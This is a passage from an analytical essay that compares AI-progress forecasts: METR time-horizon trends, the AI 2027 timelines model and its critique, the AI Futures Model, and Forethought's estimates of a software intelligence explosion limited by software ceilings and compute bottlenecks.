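When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, its level and growth rate are both lower than the original exponential's by about that percentage. The table shows what different ceilings would imply if horizons originally doubled every 3.6 months and are now 27 hours.

| Ceiling | Share reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time |
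|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 50% | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 167 hours (one month of work) | 16% | 16% | 4.3 months |
| 2,000 hours (one year of work) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.65 months |

METR would probably notice the first ceiling. The second would be very hard to detect. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, more than the 16% shortfall. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for a constant doubling time, which is twice as wide as the difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months. The third ceiling would have almost no effect on present data.

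So forecasters cannot currently use curve fitting to determine whether horizons will stop growing at a month, at a year or much later. They can use it to rule out a ceiling well below the horizons METR has already measured, as with the S-curve of February 2026, and perhaps a ceiling only slightly above them.

With such a short doubling time, some ceilings would not stay uncertain for long. If the ceiling were 167 hours, then around August 2027 the horizon would be about 84 hours, half the ceiling, while the exponential would be at 167. METR should be able to see a gap that large if it has enough tasks of the right length, but that may be hard to arrange. The statistician who commented on the Bayesian analysis estimated that only about five of the 30 longest tasks in the earlier set had times from people who had finished them. Estimates for other tasks were often wrong by more than a factor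 of three, and the gap between the curves would be only a factor of two.

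## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: forecasts with faster-than-exponential growth

METR's data could not show whether growth in time horizons will stay exponential, speed up or level off. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) therefore relied partly on arguments about what makes long tasks hard when they chose a curve for *AI 2027*. Their scenario describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

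*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provides the supporting model for the AI 2027 scenario. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

### Extending the trend to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the two methods in AI 2027's timelines forecast extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for an AI to qualify as a superhuman coder. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumes this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. That figure is a compromise between METR's doubling times of seven months since 2019 and about 3.5 months since 2024.

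The time horizon that a superhuman coder needs is largely a guess. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose a longer horizon because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects and their human completion times did not come from the best experts.

Each forecaster then divided the probability among three curves. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the slowing curve it takes 10% more.

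### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes 10% less, the whole infinite series of doublings takes

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

With D = 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. This is singular growth, with a growth exponent, p, of about 1.15. Starting from a horizon H₀, the horizon after a time t is

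H = H₀(1 − t/10D)^(−6.6)

The table shows how many months each curve takes to get from 15 minutes to three possible thresholds, before any other adjustment. The last threshold is the top of Lifland's interval.

| Each doubling takes | 1.5 months of work (10 doublings) | 10 years of work (16.3 doublings) | 1,200 years of work (23.2 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 29 | 37 | 41 |
| the same time | 45 | 73 | 104 |
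| 10% more time | 72 | 168 | 365 |

Raising the time horizon required for a superhuman coder from ten years to 1,200 years adds 31 months to the forecast on the exponential curve but only four on the superexponential one. The choice of threshold therefore matters little to a forecaster who is sure of the superexponential curve.

The time until the horizon becomes infinite is D, the length of the first doubling, divided by the shrinkage, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. With 10% shrinkage, Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for D, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away. With D fixed at 4.5 months, it is 30 months away if the shrinkage is 15% and 90 months away if the shrinkage is 5%. The first version of the model included no uncertainty about the shrinkage.

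The model then assumes that AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives, which makes every curve faster. In Lifland's version, software progress starts at about 1.1 times its pace without AI and reaches 8.5 times that pace when the superhuman coder arrives. So even the "exponential" branch grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The model also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than those they have released.

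With Lifland's other inputs at their medians, the superexponential branch gave January 2027 and the exponential branch September 2028, a difference of 20 months. The full simulation, which also varied the inputs, had a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. The curve's shape alone accounts for only a small part of the width of that interval. But it affects how much the other inputs matter, because a very high threshold can delay the date by many years only if growth is exponential or slower.

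### Reasons for expecting acceleration

Lifland and Jurkovic's first reason was that horizons had doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. This is weak evidence for steadily shrinking doubling times, because a single switch to a steeper exponential would produce the same pattern.

Later data do not clearly favour the superexponential branch either. METR's figure of 27 hours for November 2026 is for 50% success. If horizons at 80% success are still four to six times shorter, they are now about four and a half to seven hours. Without any research speed-up, the exponential branch implies about five and a half hours for that month and the superexponential branch about twelve. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then, but the estimated range is closer to what a constant doubling time of around four and a half months implies.

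Their second reason was that going from one-month to two-month tasks should take less AI progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which Lifland and his collaborators published in late 2025, develops this argument. Long projects require much the same skills, such as breaking work into parts, noticing mistakes and revising the plan, whereas very short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge. Once an AI system has these general skills, improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

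The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, doubted this for language models because they learn from huge numbers of examples, and tutorials for a week's work are far more common than records of a year's work. The objection is serious if long tasks require long training examples, but weaker if models can learn planning and error correction from shorter tasks.

The most direct argument for singular growth is about AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so such an AI might have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth stays finite at any finite amount of effective compute, so if AI can reach an infinite horizon with finite effective compute, horizon growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

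In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument only in a footnote and had doubts about it. METR scores success in absolute terms, so if an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, even if people do worse. Lifland later replied with a thought experiment about programmers who work 100 times faster than normal, and so could make 100 independent attempts in the time a normal programmer takes for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a success, they would succeed 87% of the time. A superintelligent system should do better still, so Lifland considers an infinite horizon likely but not certain.

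Even if that is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration begins, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration starts at task lengths between a few weeks and a few months. He acknowledges that the model's curve is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but he kept it because he found no comparably simple curve that fitted his intuitions better.

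Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that time horizons are already growing superexponentially for software tasks with easily checked results, because an AI that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes can work almost indefinitely. On many other tasks, poor judgement still limits what the AI can do.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main points was that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A reader had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation still gave substantial probability to a superhuman coder within a few years. This happens because, under the model's formula, the almost 36 extra doublings add only eight months on the superexponential curve, compared with more than thirteen years on the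 exponential one.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. The arguments for acceleration assume that the ease of the next doubling depends on the current horizon, so a less capable AI should be further back on the same curve. Lowering the starting horizon to one minute would delay the ten-year threshold by less than three months if the starting doubling time stayed at 4.5 months. Moving back along the curve would lengthen that doubling time to 6.8 months and delay the threshold by 23 months.

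This is a sound answer to the nanosecond example, but it requires another assumption, about the horizon at which doubling times start to shrink. The ten-year threshold is 37 months away if they start shrinking at a horizon of 15 minutes, but 63 months away if they stay at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work. The 2025 data could not distinguish these cases.

The model also fitted the past badly, according to titotal. When it was run backwards from 2025, the superexponential curve didn't match METR's earlier horizons, and the research speed-up fell below 1, which would mean that AI was slowing research down a few years earlier. Most of this came from a programming error. The code interpolated between speeds of 1.1 and 8.5, but Lifland had meant to interpolate between the gains of 0.1 and 7.5 and then add 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave a speed of 3.06 instead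 of 1.87.

Correcting the error delayed the median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest points worse. Lifland and his collaborators say the good fit was largely luck, because they had not tested the model on the past before publishing it. They paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes described in the critique.

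titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. The reply accepts that many lines fit the data. It defends modelling on the grounds that people who are deciding what to do about AI need some estimate, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

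Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. His changes moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. Accounting properly for diminishing returns to research added the most, 13 months. Starting the superexponential growth at a later horizon in many of the simulations added five months, and uncertainty about the shrinkage added one. With the programming error also fixed, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The model's handling of research therefore affected this revision considerably more than the shape of the horizon curve did.

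The second method in *Timelines Forecast*, to which Lifland gave more weight, depends less on horizon growth. It starts by estimating when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. It then adds time for horizon growth and for harder conditions, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median estimates are 18 months for horizon growth and a total of about 24 months for the other conditions.

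The first step used a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2, where 1.5 was roughly the best expert's score. Lifland and Jurkovic found that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the fitted date by around half a year. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit put it barely above the scores AI had already reached, which implied that AI would never match the best expert. This is a common problem when fitting an S-curve to early data. The choice of ceiling had little effect on the published result because the forecasters had replaced the fitted date with their own wider estimates.

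### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group released the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding standard.

The new model still extends METR's trend, but mainly to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Each doubling of the time horizon now takes fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, whereas in the old model each took less time. In the median case, each doubling takes 0.92 times as many orders of magnitude as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times as many as the first.

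The curve therefore reaches infinity at a fixed level of effective compute, and the date depends on how quickly developers reach that level. A slowdown in chip supply delays that date, an effect that a curve plotted against time would not account for.

Physical computation follows a forecast that the user supplies. Software efficiency follows a research law like the one in the opening section. Research effort depends on three things:

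- coding labour, from people and AI systems, which determines how quickly experiments can be implemented
- computation for running those experiments
- research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results

Better software raises effective compute, which makes AI systems better at coding and later at research taste. These skills then improve the software further. Limited compute for experiments would still constrain progress even if coding labour were unlimited.

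After the automated coder arrives, the horizon curve no longer affects the results. The speed of progress then depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, so improvements in taste alone would not produce accelerating growth.

Abilities in the model eventually level off at an assumed limit of intelligence, but usually too late to have much effect on how soon superintelligence arrives. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use this version to forecast coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of an AI company's programmers. They consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic because people would then always remain better than AI at some important tasks.

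This S-curve produces accelerating growth. In a simplified case, AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, so uplift is 1/(1 − s) and the gain is

uplift − 1 = s/(1 − s)

If s follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of exactly 1, this gain grows exactly exponentially. With a higher ceiling, s reaches 1 at a finite level of ability, where the gain becomes infinite, so the gain can grow faster than exponentially even while s is levelling off. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that uplift in the more complicated full model is also nearly exponential at first and accelerates as AI gets closer to the automated coder milestone.

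### How much the curve moved the dates

With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model forecast a superhuman coder for December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's superexponential branch. Both forecasts assume superexponential horizon growth, so the choice between an exponential and a superexponential curve explains none of the difference. The developers attribute about two years of it to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. They attribute about a year each to slower expected growth in computation and staff, the inclusion of experimental compute, and new values for other inputs, mostly those describing the horizon trend.

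Within the new model, though, the shape of the curve matters a great deal. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast the automated coder for 2029. Replacing the superexponential horizon curve with an exponential, and changing nothing else, delayed it by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with a doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, gave 2030, only about a year later than the superexponential curve.

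Doubling time and curve shape are partly interchangeable as inputs. A modeller can treat the faster growth since 2024 as a steeper exponential or as an early sign of a superexponential curve, and the forecast date for the automated coder is similar either way. A model that combines the recent fast doubling time with doubling times that keep shrinking may count the same acceleration twice.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecast's inputs but not the shape of its curve. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

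By August the group wanted to depend less on the horizon curve, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed and people strongly disagreed about superexponential growth. Its update that month added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. The group preferred the second.

The shape of the curve matters less in the uplift forecast because fewer doublings remain. In a simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months. The same change halved the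 time to Lifland's ten-year horizon, which was sixteen doublings away. The method's weakness is its starting estimate, because surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up may well be too optimistic.

Kokotajlo's three methods gave similar dates, and so did a comparison with the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised the figure to 75%. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

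The August forecasters still disagreed with one another:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median for the automated coder | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The shape of the horizon curve probably explains little of the two-year gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland, since both gave most weight to uplift. According to a comment from the AI Futures Project, the biggest difference outside the explicit inputs is intuition about how soon coding agents will be good enough. The tails also differ far more than the medians. Lifland and Halstead both widened the model's distribution to allow for mistakes in the model and obstacles it leaves out.

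The November revision was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and had attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

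All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is a later milestone, at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Their methods use quite different curves:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
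| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The straight-line forecast gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. Adding research feedback and a higher starting level of research taste brings the date forward by about five to seven months. Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. So the new evidence about the current pace changed the forecast more than switching between these two methods does.

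That evidence is open to dispute. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If that is right, the speed-up is below about 1.5 rather than 1.7, which would be less surprising under the August model and would weaken the case for such an early date. The straight-line forecast would change less, because it depends on how fast research taste has recently improved, whatever the cause.

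## Automated AI research with a ceiling on software: the Forethought estimates

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. What happens next depends on how fast software improves once AI does all the research, and on how much room for improvement is left. In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated both for a company whose hardware stays fixed from the day AI takes over the research. They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would bring three or more years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring ten or more.

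A year of progress here means about a tenfold increase in the effective compute used in training, which is the recent annual pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of that progress came from software, so three years of overall progress from software alone would equal six years of software progress at its recent pace.

### A jump, then feedback

In this model, full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore grows 900-fold. Progress speeds up by much less, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have no extra computation for experiments.

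Davidson and Houlden used several rough methods to estimate the size of this initial jump. A survey of five AI researchers implied a tenfold speed-up of software progress when they estimated the total directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated each source of the gain separately. A simple economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eightfold, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

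After the jump, better software supplies more AI labour, which improves the software further. The length of each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling = last doubling × 2^(0.3(1/r − 1))

Forethought's median estimate for how strongly progress responds to labour is 0.3, so doubling the labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.3, a 23% increase. Its r includes only the returns to labour, because computation is held fixed. At the median r of 1.2, the second doubling of software takes 3% less time than the first.

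The ceiling enters through r, which falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. The simulation draws its four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement | 6 OOM | 11 OOM | 16 OOM |
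| Response to extra labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With every input at its median, there is hardly any explosion after the jump, because progress speeds up by less than a third before it starts to slow. The jump itself cuts the doubling time of software, measured by how many AI researchers it is worth, from three months to eleven days. But r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or 1.8 OOM, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

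The three-year result therefore doesn't require acceleration. A sixfold jump in speed would bring three years of overall progress in one year, even if progress then stayed at its new speed. Under the model's distribution, a jump that large has a 60% chance, compared with 57% for the three-year result in the full simulation.

The same calculation for ten years of progress requires a 20-fold jump, which has a 17% chance. The simulation gives 18%, but the match is a coincidence. In 12% of the simulations, ten years or more of progress fit into four months, whereas even a 32-fold jump would produce only about five years of progress in that time if the speed then stayed constant. So at least two thirds of the ten-year results rely on acceleration. In other runs, a slowdown prevents a similar number of ten-year results that the jump alone would have produced.

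One of Forethought's variants shows the same pattern. It starts with today's AI and lets the speed-up build gradually, with the median r raised to 1.7 and the median ceiling to 14 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year almost doubles, to 32%.

### How far away the ceiling is

Davidson and Houlden estimated the room for improvement in two steps, first from the AI to the human brain and then from the brain to the best possible software. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations while growing up, so human learning would be 4 orders of magnitude more efficient. They widened this estimate to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

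For the second step, they listed ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data relative to the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10× |
| Better data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
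| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

The first row comes from a scaling law for language models, under which a network should learn from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections and, at one piece of data a second, takes in about a billion pieces in 30 years. Nobody knows whether the scaling law applies to brains.

Multiplying all the low figures gives 4 OOM, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two steps gives the range of 6 to 16 OOM. They call this input a "massive remaining uncertainty".

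The range is probably too narrow. It excludes any ceiling below 6 OOM, even though Cotra's allowances for software progress between 2020 and 2100 were all between 2 and 5. Its lower end requires at least a threefold gain from every item in the table. The starting point could also be closer to the brain than Forethought assumed. A fully automated researcher trained with 10^26 operations, more than Kaplan reports for most Claude models of 2026, would be only 2 OOM less efficient than human learning. Forethought also mentions that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion could last more than 1 OOM.

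The upper end of the range may also be too low. Some items on the list could bring larger gains than the table allows, and a new kind of AI might not have the same limits.

### Algorithms with proved limits

For a few algorithms, mathematicians can prove how much improvement is possible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the usual way takes about n^3 operations, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it could eventually fall to 2. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month.

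The Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, had the opposite history. The usual algorithm for computing it takes about n log n steps, which people had long presumed to be the limit. OpenAI found a slightly faster method in October 2026 and proved in November that the limit in the standard model of such calculations is about n times the square root of log n.

The presumed limit was too optimistic for matrix multiplication and too pessimistic for the Fourier transform, even though both were precisely stated problems that experts had studied for decades. Guesses about the limits of learning, based on comparisons with the brain, deserve less confidence.

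A proved limit of this kind also doesn't give a fixed ceiling, K, because the room for improvement depends on the size of the input. For matrices with 10,000 rows, reducing the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would reduce the computation by a factor of three, all else equal. For a Fourier transform of a million numbers, the new limit would reduce it by a factor of about four and a half. Both results describe behavior as inputs become very large and omit constant factors that can cancel the saving at practical sizes.

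Different kinds of algorithm have improved at very different rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, cites a survey of many kinds of algorithm over several decades. On large problems, almost half the kinds barely improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. AI software can keep improving after one of its algorithms reaches a limit, since developers can also change the data, the training method or the whole design.

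### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether progress accelerates depends on r. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates from Epoch AI for five kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised the range for AI to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed.

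An r below 1 would still allow rapid progress for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software becomes about 30 times as good in the first year.

Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also produces smarter AI researchers, raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, and lower it to 3 because computation for experiments would stop growing. They then replace Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month one, multiplying by 9/16 to get 1.7. They prefer the longer doubling time here because it leaves out gains that depended on growing hardware. Finally, they deduct for the progress made before full automation, which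 gives 1.2. Had they kept the nine-month doubling time, the result would have been about 2.1.

The reduction from 4 to 3 is also questionable. In the model, labour and experiments have equal shares in research. If both grew at similar rates in the past, holding computation fixed should halve r, and the same chain of adjustments would end at about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden reply that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies can't run more of those than before, so growing computation may have contributed less to past progress than it seems.

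Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the number of published papers, which stood in for research effort. Their central estimates are all above 1, but the 90% intervals are wide:

| Area | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.7–2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4–2.7 |
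| Language models | 1.1–3.2 |

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models have benefited from ideas that originated in image recognition, and counting only papers on language omits that work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each area, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

They tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computation, and estimated r at about 0.95 when labour and computation grow together. Judging by OpenAI's budget, computation contributed about two thirds of research. If computation is fixed, only labour's third remains, so every estimate is divided by three. Even the central estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

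The software doubling time affects r directly, because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's calibration, research labour doubles about every 9.7 months, so r is above 1 only if efficiency doubles faster than that. A doubling time of 4.5 months would give an r of about 2.1, Patel and Han's thirteen months would give 0.7, and sixteen months would give 0.6. Slower past progress can therefore imply that there won't be an explosion, as well as delaying one if it does happen.

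### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly research would speed up after full automation. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The growth law is then

dA/dt = cA^1.39

where c is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace according to Ho and colleagues' benchmark study. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

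4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If nothing intervened, efficiency would become infinite only about two months later.

This calculation includes no initial jump, so the first doubling after automation takes as long as a doubling does today. With Forethought's median eightfold jump, the same sequence would take about two months. If the first doubling took sixteen months instead, the sequence would take 61 months, or about five years.

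That five-year figure is calculated with r still at 1.4, but the previous section's arithmetic suggests that r should change too. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for language models and image recognition rely on doubling times of about eight and nine months. If both doubling times were sixteen months and research effort grew at the same rate, the central estimates would fall from 1.9 and 1.3 to about 0.95 and 0.7. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, and the tenfold speed-up would never happen.

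The λ value is another weakness. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either alone. In the next table, that ratio stays fixed while the other assumptions change.

| First doubling | λ | Time to tenfold speed | Efficiency gain by then |
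|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.40 | 17 months | 2.6 OOM |
| 4.5 months | 1.0 | 23 months | 3.6 OOM |
| 4.5 months | 0.6 | 37 months | 6.0 OOM |
| 16 months | 1.40 | 61 months | 2.6 OOM |
| 16 months | 0.6 | 132 months | 6.0 OOM |

With Forethought's λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes more than twice as long and uses up far more of the room below the software ceiling. Both the first doubling time and λ change the date of the speed-up, but λ also changes how far away the ceiling has to be for it to happen.

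### Adding a ceiling to the calculation

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, but their calculation has no ceiling. Nine doublings are a 512-fold gain, or 2.7 OOM, well below Forethought's lowest ceiling of 6 OOM. A ceiling within Forethought's range could still make a difference.

That is true if growth continues normally until software is close to the ceiling. If growth stops abruptly at the ceiling, it prevents the tenfold speed-up only if it is less than 2.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) away. If growth is logistic, with its rate multiplied by 1 − A/K, the ceiling prevents the speed-up if it is less than about 3.5 OOM away. In both cases, a ceiling 6 OOM away hardly affects the first seventeen months.

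Forethought's rule gives a very different result because r starts falling immediately. It falls from 1.4 to 1 after 28% of the distance to the ceiling. With 6 OOM of room, acceleration ends after 1.7 OOM, when progress is still less than three times as fast as at the start. The table shows the highest speed under each rule, relative to the starting speed.

| Room for improvement | Abrupt stop | Logistic limit | Forethought's falling r |
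|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOM | 15× | 6.5× | 1.7× |
| 6 OOM | 220× | 96× | 2.6× |
| 16 OOM | over 1 million× | over 700,000× | 10× |

Under Forethought's rule, a tenfold speed-up from feedback alone requires about 16 orders of magnitude of room for software to improve, which is the top of Forethought's range. How returns decline therefore matters more than whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might fall sooner than their rule assumes, if further gains require huge experiments, or might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

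Existing data are of little use in choosing between these rules, just as early data on any S-curve are of little use in estimating its ceiling. A forecaster who expects extreme acceleration needs evidence that r would stay high over several orders of magnitude, while one who expects research to become a few times faster can rely mostly on the initial jump.

### Computation for experiments

Even a high r might not produce an explosion if AI researchers run out of computation for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computation in research. They derive three conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware:

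- if σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the simple model
- if σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must be greater than β
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves

Forethought's model uses the middle case. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, so they think a σ below 1 practically rules out an explosion.

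They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by buying a lot more computation per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The data gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

The result reversed when they measured computation by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment needed more computation, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they make the largest training runs and the experiments more efficient by the same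 factor.

Neither estimate is strong, because there are only 27 observations and the companies did not publish how much computation they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the computation used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

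Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives some support to the second version. His team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and test. But Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers might become even better at learning from small experiments.

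A bottleneck can also allow a large speed-up before it takes effect. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers a σ of about 0.83, at which labour and computation are complements. Even unlimited AI labour then makes software progress only about 30 times as fast. This limit rules out endless acceleration, but it is close to the top of Forethought's range for the initial jump, so a jump of the size Forethought estimates may still be possible without sustained feedback.

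### Limits to working in parallel

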